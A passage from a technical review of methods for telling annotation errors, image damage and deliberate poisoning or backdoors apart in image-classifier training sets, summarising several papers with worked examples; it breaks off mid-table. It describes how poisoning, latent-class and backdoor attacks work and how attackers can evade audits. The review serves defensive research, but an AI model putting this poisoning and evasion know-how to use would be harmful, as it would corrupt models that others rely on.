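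The calculation requires clean labels, so the owner of a suspect dataset can't use it to check whether the dataset is safe. It is more useful to researchers choosing which pairs of classes to test.

### Limits of the audit

Dey and Islam tested one dataset, one victim network, one poison budget and one working trigger. A second trigger, a patch in one corner, reached only 32% attack success before any defence, so it is a poor test of the audit. They deleted suspicious pictures but did not try correcting their labels or giving them less weight.

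A bigger limitation may be that DINOv2's features are best suited to ordinary photographs. A simple vote among neighbours in those features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly, better than the ResNet-32 that the audit protects, so an owner who has them might do better to build the classifier on them. The audit would be most valuable for images such as medical scans or satellite pictures, but DINOv2's features may be much worse for these, and Dey and Islam have not tested the audit on them.

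The audit is also weak against an attacker who knows how it works. When the attacker chose flips to avoid the prototype score, that score found almost none, while the cruder neighbour score still found more than half. However, using a score the attacker had not planned for did not clearly make the model safer. In one comparison, a defence that caught 45% of the flips did about as well after retraining as one that caught 28%.

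Hiding weakened the attack. In the dog-to-cat attack, the success rate fell from about 95% to less than 30%, even when the defender deleted nothing. Dey and Islam warn that a stronger attacker could redesign the labels to evade the audit, so the lower figure may understate the risk.

### Giving an unknown class a known label

An attacker can also teach a classifier to accept something that isn't on its list of classes. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) call this a latent-class attack in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The attacker adds pictures of an unlisted class and labels them all as a listed one. For example, a building's access control system could learn to treat a group of strangers as staff.

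Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing one class from the list and relabelling all its training pictures as another class. If trucks are removed and relabelled "deer", for example, the network has nine possible answers and learns to label trucks as deer. Across all 90 ordered pairs of classes, the networks gave the attacker's label to an average of 93.4% of new pictures from the removed class. The average for a clean nine-class network would be 11%, because it must assign each of these pictures to one of its nine classes. Accuracy on the listed classes was 93.0%, against 93.5% without the attack. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, attack success was 77.2% and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.6%.

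The attack needs no trigger, and the owner's test set won't reveal the problem because it has no pictures of the unlisted class. However, the relabelled pictures made up a large share of the CIFAR-10 training set, one tenth.

Web searches can produce the same fault by accident, such as pictures of flies labelled "ladybug". A classifier trained on many of these pictures will probably call flies ladybugs, whether the labels were wrong by accident or on purpose. As with an attack, accuracy on the listed classes can fail to reveal this damage if flies are not one of those classes.

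The neighbour score should fail here even with perfect features. If every truck is labelled "deer", a truck's nearest neighbours are other trucks with the same wrong label, so its score is close to zero. Looking for separate groups within each class is more promising, although Yang and colleagues point out that a separate group is not necessarily a different class.

They propose a detector for people who have the finished network but not its training set. It needs 30 clean pictures of each listed class. The detector searches for an artificial picture that the network classifies confidently even though the picture's features resemble none of the listed classes. A clean network should have few such pictures. In a poisoned network, the search can produce rough images of the hidden class, such as cross shapes when the attacker hid airplanes.

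The detector's AUROC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet. Two existing backdoor detectors scored 0.60 or less, as expected, because they were designed for attacks with triggers. Each test included only ten clean networks, so the false alarm rate is uncertain.

### How few labels can change one prediction

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask how many labels an attacker must change to alter the answer for one chosen test example. They study linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If x_t is the chosen example and y_t is the label the attacker wants, the number is

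r = the smallest number of training examples with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ, over all linear classifiers f with f(x_t) = y_t.

The attacker relabels exactly those examples, and f then fits the whole training set.

Suppose each picture is a single number. Four pictures labelled "0" have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four labelled "4" have the values 6, 7, 8 and 9. To get a test picture at 3.5 classified as "4", the attacker has to relabel only the picture at 4. A test picture at 1.5 is further from the boundary, so the attacker has to relabel three pictures.

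In real data, Gupta and colleagues found a handwritten 0 that a linear classifier could label "4" after two of the 1,404 training labels were changed. Each digit in this dataset is stored as 16 numbers describing the pen strokes, not as a photograph. They prove that finding the exact minimum number of label changes is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset. Their program instead calculates a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, it splits the training set into small parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the results. For the upper limit, it adds many copies of the test example with the wanted label, trains a classifier, and counts how many of the original examples that classifier gets wrong.

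| Task | Training examples | Average lower limit | Average upper limit | Wanted label after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Pullover or shirt (Fashion-MNIST) | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |

The limits are far apart, so the true minimum is often unknown. The definition only requires that *some* linear classifier fit the changed labels and give the wanted answer, but ordinary training may find a different one. On the digits, ordinary training gave the wanted answer only 17% of the time (last column). The figure for clothes probably overstates how hard the attack is, because r includes any pullovers and shirts that a linear classifier would confuse without an attack.

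On a dataset of census records, Gupta and colleagues added random label flips to the ones the attacker had chosen, bringing the total to two or four times the upper limit. Accuracy fell sharply, but the targeted test examples were no more likely to get the label the attacker wanted.

Some training methods come with a proof that no choice of flips up to a given number can change a prediction. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) obtains such proofs by training many classifiers on random samples of the data with added noise. When the task is to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the proofs cover flips of up to 3.5% of the training set. That is slightly more than FLIP's 3%, but on a much easier task. For label flipping, the added noise improved on plain random sampling only when there were two classes.

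## Methods that try to sort several faults at once

A single suspicion score for each example is enough if the dataset's owner already knows which fault to look for. But a high loss can come from a wrong label, a damaged image or a good photograph of an unusual object, and some poisoned examples have a low loss. Several research groups have therefore tried to find out why an example is hard to learn, mostly by tracking it through training.

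### Metadata Archaeology

One approach is to make examples with known faults and see which other examples the network learns in the same way. Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, call their version MAP-D. It has four steps:

1. **Build reference sets.** A program assembles 250 training examples of each kind: typical pictures, atypical pictures, pictures with random labels, pictures with added Gaussian noise, grids of random pixels with random labels, and pictures from outside the dataset. The typical and atypical pictures come from an existing ranking of how reliably networks classify each picture. The Gaussian noise has σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet, which leaves most pictures recognisable.
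2. **Train and record.** The reference sets join the rest of the training data, and the program records the loss of every example after each epoch. Each example now has a loss curve.
3. **Find the nearest curves.** For every other example, the program finds the 20 reference curves closest to its own. The distance between curves s and g is √(Σₜ (sₜ − gₜ)²), where t runs over the epochs.
4. **Count the votes.** If 14 of the 20 curves come from the random-label set, the method gives a 70% probability that the label is wrong.

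Here are some invented losses, with one average curve for each set instead of 250 separate ones.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 | Distance from the unknown picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical pictures | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.21 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Random labels | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.18 |
| Unknown picture | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | – |

The unknown picture is closest to the noisy ones. By epoch 20 the network has memorised nearly everything, so the final loss alone would be little help in telling the faults apart.

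Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, using another 250 examples of each kind. With the four kinds that were easiest to separate, it classified 81.9% of examples correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. With all six, accuracy was about 78%. The two added kinds were pictures from outside the dataset and "random output", which seems to mean random labels. The researchers report that these two are hard to tell apart. If "random output" does mean random labels, the 81.9% figure leaves out ordinary mislabelled pictures. If accuracy on the other four kinds stayed the same, it would be about 70% on the two added kinds.

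Some of the real ImageNet pictures that the method put in the random-label group had wrong labels, such as a digital watch. Others didn't show the labelled object clearly, or contained several objects, so more than one label would fit. The group is better described as pictures that the network learns in the same way as mislabelled ones.

The probabilities are also useful for training. Siddiqui and colleagues replaced each label with a mixture,

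new label = P(clean) × given label + P(noisy) × network's prediction.

At extremely high noise, this gave 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for an earlier method that splits the losses into two groups. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 16.5% and 6.5%. Accuracy fell a lot when the researchers rounded the probabilities to yes or no.

The method can only match a picture to one of its reference sets, and none of them contained poison. A stamped truck that the network learns unusually fast, with losses of say 0.4, 0.0 and 0.0, would be closest to the typical pictures in the table above. Adding a reference set of stamped pictures could itself plant a backdoor, because the network trains on the reference sets. Tran and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 with only 250 stamped and relabelled pictures. The owner could discard the network after the audit, but would still have to guess what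 the attacker's trigger looks like.

### Second-split forgetting

A network learns both mislabelled and rare pictures late, so learning time doesn't distinguish them well. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) adds a measure of how quickly the network forgets each picture.

The method splits the training set at random into two equal halves, A and B. It trains a network on A until the network fits every label, then continues training the same network on B alone. For each example in A it records two times:

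- **Learning time:** the epoch of training on A after which the network always gives the example's label.
- **Forgetting time:** the epoch of training on B after which the network never gives it.

Suppose a network trains on half A of CIFAR-10, then on half B, and A contains a truck labelled "deer". B has about 2,500 other trucks, nearly all labelled "truck", so training on B soon corrects the network's answer. If A instead contains a correctly labelled truck of a very rare type, training on B does little to change the answer, because B has few pictures like it. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model, which eventually forgets rare examples too, but much later than mislabelled ones.

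| Kind of example | When the network learns it | When the network forgets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | early | rarely or never |
| Mislabelled | often late | quickly |
| Rare | late | slowly |
| Complex | late | rarely or never |

They tested each kind separately. For rare examples, they built 20 broad classes from CIFAR-100, each with five subgroups of between 32 and 500 pictures. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, but forgetting time hardly did. For complex examples, they combined MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and mislabelled 10% of each. The network learnt many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled examples, but forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner.

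The table gives the AUROC for finding random wrong labels, which made up 10% of each dataset. (Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.)

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Share of epochs on A with the given label | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Average confidence in the given label on A | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
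| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

The paper states that forgetting time beats the older scores on every dataset, but confidence does slightly better on CIFAR-10 and the share of epochs does better on CIFAR-100. The combination is best on all three datasets. Forgetting time is also a safer way to choose which examples to remove. Removing the examples that the network learnt last lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, probably because many were rare and useful. Removing the ones it forgot first lowered accuracy less than random removal, even when all the labels were correct.

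A network can also quickly forget images that are correctly labelled. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to separate horses from airplanes, it quickly forgot horses against a blue background and airplanes against a green one, because it had been relying on the background. The method is also sensitive to the learning rate used on half B. If the rate is too low, a large network can fit B without forgetting anything in A.

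The tests included neither poisoned nor damaged pictures. A random split would probably hide a backdoor, because half of the stamped pictures would land in B and the network would still learn the trigger from them. Systematic annotation errors could also go undetected, because annotators who often label trucks as automobiles would do so in both halves. Training on a trusted half B might expose both faults, but the owner would need thousands of checked examples.

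### H-CAT: which measure finds which fault

Many other measures of difficulty exist, but their inventors often tested them only on random label errors. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, compared 13 of them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using the H-CAT toolkit. In more than 14,000 runs, they put one type of fault at a time into 5% to 50% of the training images and tested how well each measure ranked the faulty ones.

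| Fault | How they made it | How hard it was to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random wrong label | any other class, equally likely | among the easiest |
| Look-alike wrong label | a similar class, such as "truck" for an automobile | harder |
| Mild change to the picture | Gaussian noise, or altered texture | depended on the measure |
| Unrelated picture | a picture from the other dataset | among the easiest |
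| Unusual view | subject shifted partly out of frame, or magnified | among the hardest |

Measures that track the network's confidence or margin throughout training did best overall. This agrees with Pickler and colleagues' later finding that the averaged margin was the most reliable way to find wrong labels. Gradient-based measures did well when few examples were faulty but fell behind as the share of faulty examples rose. Nearly all the measures got worse as that share approached one half, when it is no longer clear whether the faulty or the clean examples are the exception.

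Seedat and colleagues call the look-alike errors "instance" errors, meaning they depend on the picture. However, their published code generates these errors from a table that maps each class to a similar one, so they depend on the class instead. The result therefore provides little evidence about pictures that are individually hard to label.

Their advice on choosing a measure is also hard to reconcile with their results. They recommend distance from the class average mainly for changes to the pictures, but report that it works very well on look-alike label errors. Dey and Islam's results with a similar score support using it to find label errors, at least when the features come from a network that was not trained on those labels.

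Stronger damage also raised every difficulty score. In one test, the researchers increased the standard deviation of the added noise from 0.5 to 2, and the scores based on loss and gradients changed the most. A high score can therefore mean a different fault or more of the same one. Seedat and colleagues, who did not test poisoned data, state that these measures cannot identify which type of fault a dataset has.

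### Influence: wrong labels stand out, damaged pictures don't

Other detectors estimate how much each training example influences the network. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared four of these. The most successful was self-influence, which adds up how far training on an example lowers the loss on that same example:

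self-influence = Σₜ (learning rate / batch size) × ‖gradient of the example's loss‖²,

where t runs over the training steps that include the example. A truck labelled "deer" conflicts with what the network learns from other trucks, so its gradient stays large for longer.

The researchers took a tenth of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, gave 10% of the examples one kind of fault, and fine-tuned networks pretrained on other images or on CIFAR-10 itself. Self-influence detected random label errors well but did worse when the errors affected only one class, which is a concern because an attacker may well target one class.

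None of the four signals could find pictures with altered brightness or added stripes, or groups of pictures from another dataset. To test such groups, the researchers added pictures of one kind, such as an item of clothing, to CIFAR-10 and gave them all the same randomly chosen label. The network learnt to classify them perfectly. Nothing else in the training set contradicted the label, so the pictures caused no lasting conflict. A latent-class attack, in which trucks are an unlisted class and all carry the label "deer", has the same structure and might escape detection for the same reason.

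The method may have failed on damaged pictures partly because the researchers used gradients from only the last layer to save time. Earlier layers may respond more to stripes or brightness. The researchers excluded deliberate poisoning from the study and describe identifying the type of fault in a mixed training set as an open problem.

### Pointwise mutual information

In *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information*, Yang and Weng (2025) score each example by how strongly its image and label are associated. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A clear image of a 7 makes the label "7" much more likely, so the pair scores high.

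A network called a variational autoencoder first compresses each picture to a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together. The score of example i is then

I(xᵢ; yᵢ) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(n_x + 1) − ψ(n_y + 1).

N is the number of examples and k is a chosen number of neighbours. Roughly, n_y counts the examples with the same label, and n_x counts the pictures with *any* label that are at least as close as the k-th nearest one with the same label. ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the score is about ln(k × N / (n_x × n_y)).

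Suppose there are 60,000 digits, 6,000 for each label, and k is 5. Each picture below carries the label "7".

| Picture | n_x | Approximate score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear 7 | 5 | ln 10 = 2.3 |
| A smudge that could be any digit | 50 | ln 1 = 0 |
| A clear 1, mislabelled | 500 | ln 0.1 = −2.3 |
| A 7 so warped that it looks like a 1 | 500 | ln 0.1 = −2.3 |

Yang and Weng tested the score on MNIST. When they raised the share of random wrong labels from 20% to 50%, the average score fell from 1.22 to 0.53. This is close to what theory predicts. If every picture clearly showed its digit, and a share e of the labels were wrong, the true mutual information would be

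ln 10 + (1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e ln(e/9),

which is 1.36 at 20% and 0.51 at 50%. Mislabelled examples consistently had negative scores.

They then changed the pictures but kept the labels. The scores stayed stable under strong Gaussian noise and under slight rotation and scaling, but fell sharply when warping distorted the digits beyond recognition. The method therefore tends to keep pictures that are noisy but readable, so it would be a poor way to find a faulty camera.

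A low score alone cannot show whether the label or the picture is at fault. The last two rows of the toy table have the same score, but one example needs a new label and the other is already labeled correctly. The average score is also ambiguous, since 1.22 could mean that all the pictures are clear and just over 20% of the labels are wrong, or that all the labels are correct and about 47% of the pictures are unreadable.

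The evidence is also limited to one easy dataset and a simple linear classifier. Under label noise, choosing high-scoring examples improved accuracy by up to 15% over choosing at random, but Yang and Weng did not compare their method with other detectors or test it on poisoned data. A stamped and relabelled picture would probably score like an ordinary mislabelled one if the compression did not capture the stamp, while a faint clean-label poison could look normal.

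*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracks mutual information during training under six backdoor attacks. At certain phases, it changed differently for backdoored examples than for clean classes, and the pattern also varied between attacks. The paper does not try to separate backdoors from accidental faults.

### Several attacks in one training set

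Web collections are open to anyone, so one training set could contain poison from several attackers. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put seven backdoors into CIFAR-10 at once and six into a collection of German traffic signs. The triggers included a small checkerboard, a single pixel, faint patterns over the whole picture, and stripes used in a clean-label attack. Each attack had its own target class, and no picture carried two triggers. They poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% of the traffic signs.

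Most of the attacks still worked when combined, but the effects of some changed. On traffic signs, the single-pixel backdoor succeeded 1% of the time on its own and 93% of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suggest that the checkerboard, which was in the same corner, led the network to focus on that corner. Testing one fault at a time would not reveal such effects.

In experiments that tracked loss curves, the network learnt some backdoored examples faster than clean ones and others more slowly. The speed also depended on how many examples were poisoned. The network learnt pictures blended with random noise more slowly than clean pictures when there were few blended pictures, and faster when there were many. Methods that look only for a fast-falling loss will therefore miss some attacks.

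Their own defence, BaDLoss, adapts MAP-D. It uses only one reference set of 250 examples known to be clean, and trains for 30 epochs. Each example's score is based on the average distance between its loss curve and the 50 nearest clean curves. BaDLoss then deletes the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. The table gives clean accuracy followed by average attack success, in percent.

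| Defence | CIFAR-10, seven attacks | Traffic signs, six attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.8 / 81.1 | 97.1 / 89.2 |
| Activation clustering | 91.8 / 83.2 | 97.8 / 88.8 |
| Deleting examples with the lowest early loss | 90.7 / 63.9 | 97.1 / 86.2 |
| Spectral signatures | 90.8 / 46.4 | 96.6 / 80.8 |
| BaDLoss | 88.4 / 8.0 | 94.8 / 10.3 |

BaDLoss did far better than the other defences, but part of its advantage may come from deleting more examples. Spectral signatures and the low-loss method each deleted 15% of the examples, while BaDLoss deleted 40% of CIFAR-10, or 20,000 of its 50,000 images. Only about 4,000 were poisoned, so at least 16,000 of the deleted images were good. BaDLoss was also weaker against two attacks than its averages suggest. The striped clean-label attack still succeeded 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, and one attack on traffic signs succeeded 49% of the time.

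Against single attacks, BaDLoss cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 4%, though accuracy on clean pictures fell to 85%. On traffic signs, the average attack success rate was 33% with BaDLoss and 10% with Neural Cleanse, an older method that searches for a small trigger. Alex and colleagues also warn that BaDLoss may delete too many examples from small classes, and that an attacker could design poisoned pictures whose loss curves match those of clean ones.

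The BaDLoss experiments did not include annotation errors or accidental image damage. BaDLoss would probably also give high scores to many mislabelled pictures, since they too have unusual loss curves, and it cannot identify the type of fault because its only reference set is clean.

### Faults in combination

Faults can also occur together in one picture, as when an annotator mislabels a blurred photograph. In a small test, Seedat and colleagues combined Gaussian noise or altered texture with label errors that confused similar-looking classes. The measures that did well on each fault separately also did well on the combinations.

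In 2026, Islam and colleagues found a harder case by generating wrong labels from the damage to the pictures, so that a wrong label could still be plausible for what remained visible. Networks then fitted the mislabelled examples as easily as the clean ones, and the usual gap between their losses disappeared. Two methods that depend on that gap failed in the same high-noise settings. Seedat and colleagues probably got different results because they chose wrong labels by class, regardless of what the damage had hidden. Real annotators look at the damaged picture, so Islam and colleagues' test is likely more realistic.

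The table lists the faults on which researchers tested each method.

| Method | Wrong labels | Damaged pictures | Poison | Tries to name the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAP-D | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Second-split forgetting | yes | no | no | partly |
| The 13 measures in H-CAT | yes | yes | no | no |
| Influence signals | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pointwise mutual information | yes | yes | no | no |
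| BaDLoss | no | no | yes | no |

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that combined annotation errors, accidental image damage and data poisoning in one training set and then tried to tell them apart.

Results on separate faults may not carry over to a training set that contains several at once. BaDLoss, for example, deletes a fixed 40% of the training set, and about 40% of the "worst" labels in CIFAR-10N (roughly 20,000) are wrong. If the loss curves of these mislabelled pictures were all further from the clean ones than the loss curves of the poisoned pictures were, BaDLoss would delete only pictures with annotation errors and leave every poisoned picture in place.

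## How far the data can show whether a fault is deliberate

A training set can show that something is wrong with a picture or its label without showing why. Accidents and attacks share many of the signs that a detector can measure.

The table lists the usual signs of each fault. The feature-space column describes a network that has not yet fitted the suspect labels, except for backdoors and learning-blocking changes, which are easiest to see in a network trained on the suspect set. The loss entry for targeted poison is inferred from how the attack works.

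| Fault | Does the label fit the picture? | Loss during training | Position in feature space | Concentration in classes | Effect on clean accuracy | Most likely confusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotation error | no | high at first, low once memorised | near its true class | often in look-alike classes | falls as errors increase | label-only attack |
| Input noise | yes, if the subject is visible | higher with heavier damage | scattered, or grouped if one fault damaged many pictures | usually none | small unless damage is heavy and common | good picture of an unusual subject |
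| Learning-blocking change | yes | falls very fast | grouped by the added pattern | whole classes | collapses if the whole set is altered | fixed fault in one camera |
| Targeted poison | yes | probably high at first | near the target picture | one class | almost none | mild input noise |
| Trigger backdoor | no, except in clean-label versions | often falls very fast | separate group within the target class | one target class | almost none | natural feature, such as a logo |
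| Label-only attack | no | much like an annotation error | near its true class | usually one pair of classes | small fall | annotation error |

### Exceptions to each sign

A label that doesn't fit its picture may be an accident or an attack. Dey and Islam describe their audit for label-only backdoors as mechanically a label-error finder. Sometimes the mismatch is not an error. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of ImageNet pictures, annotators selected another label at least as often as the official one. CIFAR-100 has pictures of a man holding a flatfish that are officially labelled "flatfish", but *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* reports that annotators tended to choose "man".

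Loss early in training helps to separate a simple backdoor from ordinary mistakes, but networks learn some backdoors slowly and some honest mistakes quickly. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, networks memorised human errors more easily than synthetic errors with the same average confusion rates, apparently because people mislabel pictures that are misleading. Loss is even less help with label-only attacks. When Dey and Islam ranked training pictures by the loss of the finished network, the AUROC for finding dogs relabelled as cats was 0.757. Li and colleagues got the same figure for human errors on CIFAR-10N after 40 epochs. The exact match is a coincidence, but it shows that an attack and an accident can look very similar when judged by loss.

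An image's position in feature space depends on the network that computes the features, so a picture of a dog relabelled as a cat can lie among dogs in one network and among cats in another. A separate group within a class may be poisoned images, a batch of mislabelled pictures, or correctly labelled pictures of an uncommon breed of dog.

A surplus of wrong labels between one pair of classes, such as cats and dogs, looks suspicious but could come from either an attacker or careless annotators. In the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam counted 1,500 flips, of which 1,416 were on dogs and 1,499 carried the label "cat". Symmetric noise would almost never produce this pattern. But people also confuse animals with other animals, and cat to dog is one of the standard confusions that researchers simulate, as in *Drainage*.

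Honest errors are concentrated in other kinds of data too. In *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023), people labelling aerial scenes made more errors in some categories than in others, and in nearly every category a few pictures were mislabelled unusually often. Software can also concentrate errors in particular classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* describes two ImageNet classes whose pictures were mixed together, probably by the automated search that collected them, and annotators could not separate them.

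An attack's label flips need not all involve one pair of classes. In FLIP's truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on trucks and 1,209 of the 1,500 were to "deer", so about a fifth had another label. Which classes are confused is probably better evidence of intent than how concentrated the errors are. People rarely mistake trucks for deer, so a large number of such errors is more suspicious than the same number between dogs and cats.

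Clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether a fault is deliberate, since a backdoor can leave it almost unchanged and honest mistakes can lower it. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, ordinary training gave 92.9% accuracy with clean labels, 87.8% with the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N (9% wrong) and 77.7% with the "worst" labels (40% wrong). Synthetic errors with the same average confusion rates as the "worst" labels gave accuracy nine points higher than those labels did. FLIP's 3% of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about three points, and a somewhat larger number of honest errors could lower it by the same amount. The owner of a suspect dataset also may not know that accuracy has fallen, because they have no network trained on clean labels for comparison.

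### Why most flagged pictures are not poison

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag accidents if accidents are much more common than attacks. Suppose a training set of 50,000 pictures has 2,500 annotation errors and 250 poisoned pictures. A detector that flags 90% of both and 2% of the other pictures would flag 2,250 annotation errors, 225 poisoned pictures and 945 pictures with neither fault.

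| Group | Pictures | Share flagged | Number flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotation errors | 2,500 | 90% | 2,250 |
| Poisons | 250 | 90% | 225 |
| All other pictures | 47,250 | 2% | 945 |
| Total | 50,000 | – | 3,420 |

Of the 3,420 flagged pictures, 225 (6.6%) are poisoned, about 66% have annotation errors, and 28% have nothing wrong with them. A flagged picture is still much more likely to be poisoned than one picked at random, since poisoned pictures make up only 0.5% of the whole set.

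The owner can't detect the attack from the number of flags alone, because a training set with 2,750 annotation errors and no poison would also produce 3,420 flags on average. The owner would also have to know that the normal error rate is 5.0% and not 5.5%, and few owners know it that precisely.

A second check can help if it responds to poison but rarely to annotation errors. Suppose it looks for a mark shared by many flagged pictures, which appears in 90% of the poisoned pictures but only 1% of the other flagged ones. It would select about 203 poisoned pictures and 32 others, so 86% of its selection would be poisoned. A check that responds equally to poison and annotation errors could remove the 945 good pictures, but this would raise the share of poisoned pictures to only 9%.

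The same arithmetic applies to whole networks. Suppose ten of 1,000 networks have backdoors, and a detector flags nine of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of the flagged networks have a backdoor. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, complain that researchers test almost all defences only on networks with backdoors and don't report how often the defences flag clean ones. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how likely a flagged network is to have a backdoor.

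### Two truths, one dataset

Better detectors would improve these numbers, but some limits apply to every method. One concerns malicious noise, in which chance decides which examples are open to corruption, at a rate η, and an adversary can then replace both the picture and the label. Suppose the owner wants a classifier whose error rate is below a. Diochnos presents a proof, based on a theorem of Kearns and Li, that no training method can guarantee this if

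η ≥ a/(1 + a).

For a = 0.05, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

The proof uses only two pictures, u and v. Picture u is a truck and makes up a share 1 − a of the pictures the classifier will receive. Picture v makes up the remaining share a and is either a truck or an automobile, but the training method has no prior information about which. A classifier that gets v wrong has an error rate of at least a, so it misses the target.

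Whenever chance allows, the adversary replaces the example with v and gives it the wrong label. The training set then has three kinds of example:

- u with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − a)
- v with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)a
- v with the wrong label, with probability η

The adversary wants v to appear equally often with each label. This requires (1 − η)a = η, which gives η = a/(1 + a).

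With a = 0.05 and 10,500 training examples, the adversary replaces 500 on average. Of the 10,000 honest examples, 9,500 are u and 500 are v.

| What v really is | u labelled "truck" | v labelled "truck" | v labelled "automobile" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck | 9,500 | 500 honest | 500 false |
| Automobile | 9,500 | 500 false | 500 honest |

Both rows give the same training set, so whatever label the classifier assigns to v, it is wrong in one of the two cases. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the probabilities stay the same. A higher noise rate doesn't help either, because the adversary can leave the surplus examples unchanged. This kind of proof is called the method of induced distributions, because the adversary makes two different correct labelings induce the same distribution of training data.

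The limit is stricter for a more ambitious target. For an error rate below 1%, it is just under 1% noise.

The adversary needs control over the pictures. If it could change only labels, there would be about 525 copies of v, and it could corrupt only the 25 selected by chance. The other 500 would still carry the correct label, so a majority vote would identify it. This is why Diochnos can show that learning is possible under malicious *label* noise at any rate below one half.

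The theorem is about which label is true, but a small extension also covers intent. Suppose nobody tampers with anything, v is an ambiguous picture that makes up 9.5% of the collection, and annotators guess its label. The expected counts are again 9,500, 500 and 500. The training set shows that the labels of v conflict, but not whether there was an adversary.

This limit is a worst case. In practice, a person could look at v and probably see whether it is a truck, but the training method in the theorem has only the examples it receives. The theorem therefore limits what a method can guarantee without outside knowledge, and does not predict what will happen every time 5% of a training set is bad.

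### When a trigger is also a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. A feature here is anything a picture either has or lacks, such as cat ears, a blue sky or a white square in the corner.

Khaddaj and colleagues generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto ImageNet pictures of cats, leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then made the trained network more likely to classify it as a cat. Photographs from people who dress up their cats might have the same effect. The researchers ask whether a detector should flag such pictures.

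An attacker may not need to alter the training set. Adding a small tennis ball to a test picture can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet classify the picture as "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made networks more likely to classify them as "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that networks trained on clean data have natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor, including small patches that work much like BadNets triggers.

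These examples make the argument persuasive, but they don't prove it. The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, and a forensic test might detect the pasting. Pichler and colleagues prove a formal version. Their detector receives the whole training set and an exact description of how clean examples are distributed, and must decide whether an attacker replaced some of the examples. It has to work for every possible combination of clean data and backdoor in which the two differ almost completely. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can do better than random guessing in the worst case. If the number is finite, detection requires a large enough training set, which for images the size of CIFAR-10's and an error probability of 10% means at least 10^3,697 examples.

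A simple case shows how such a number can arise. Suppose clean pictures are grids of random pixels, and the attacker secretly chooses a thousandth of all possible grids and draws every training picture from those. The data show no sign of the attack until some grid appears twice. There are about 10^7,398 possible grids, so a repeat becomes likely only when the number of training pictures approaches roughly 10^3,698, the square root of the number of grids the attacker chose.

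Real photographs are very different from random grids, so the figure has little bearing on any particular dataset. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific situations, but conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker. They illustrate this with a small simulation in which the detector checked one statistic of the training data. An attacker who knew the statistic moved about half of 150 examples and reversed their labels in a way that left the statistic's distribution unchanged. This altered the trained classifier, but the detector did not detect the change (p = 0.24).

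### What real defences assume

The reply to both arguments is that working defences make assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumptions each one makes, and add an assumption of their own.

| Assumption | Example of a defence | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
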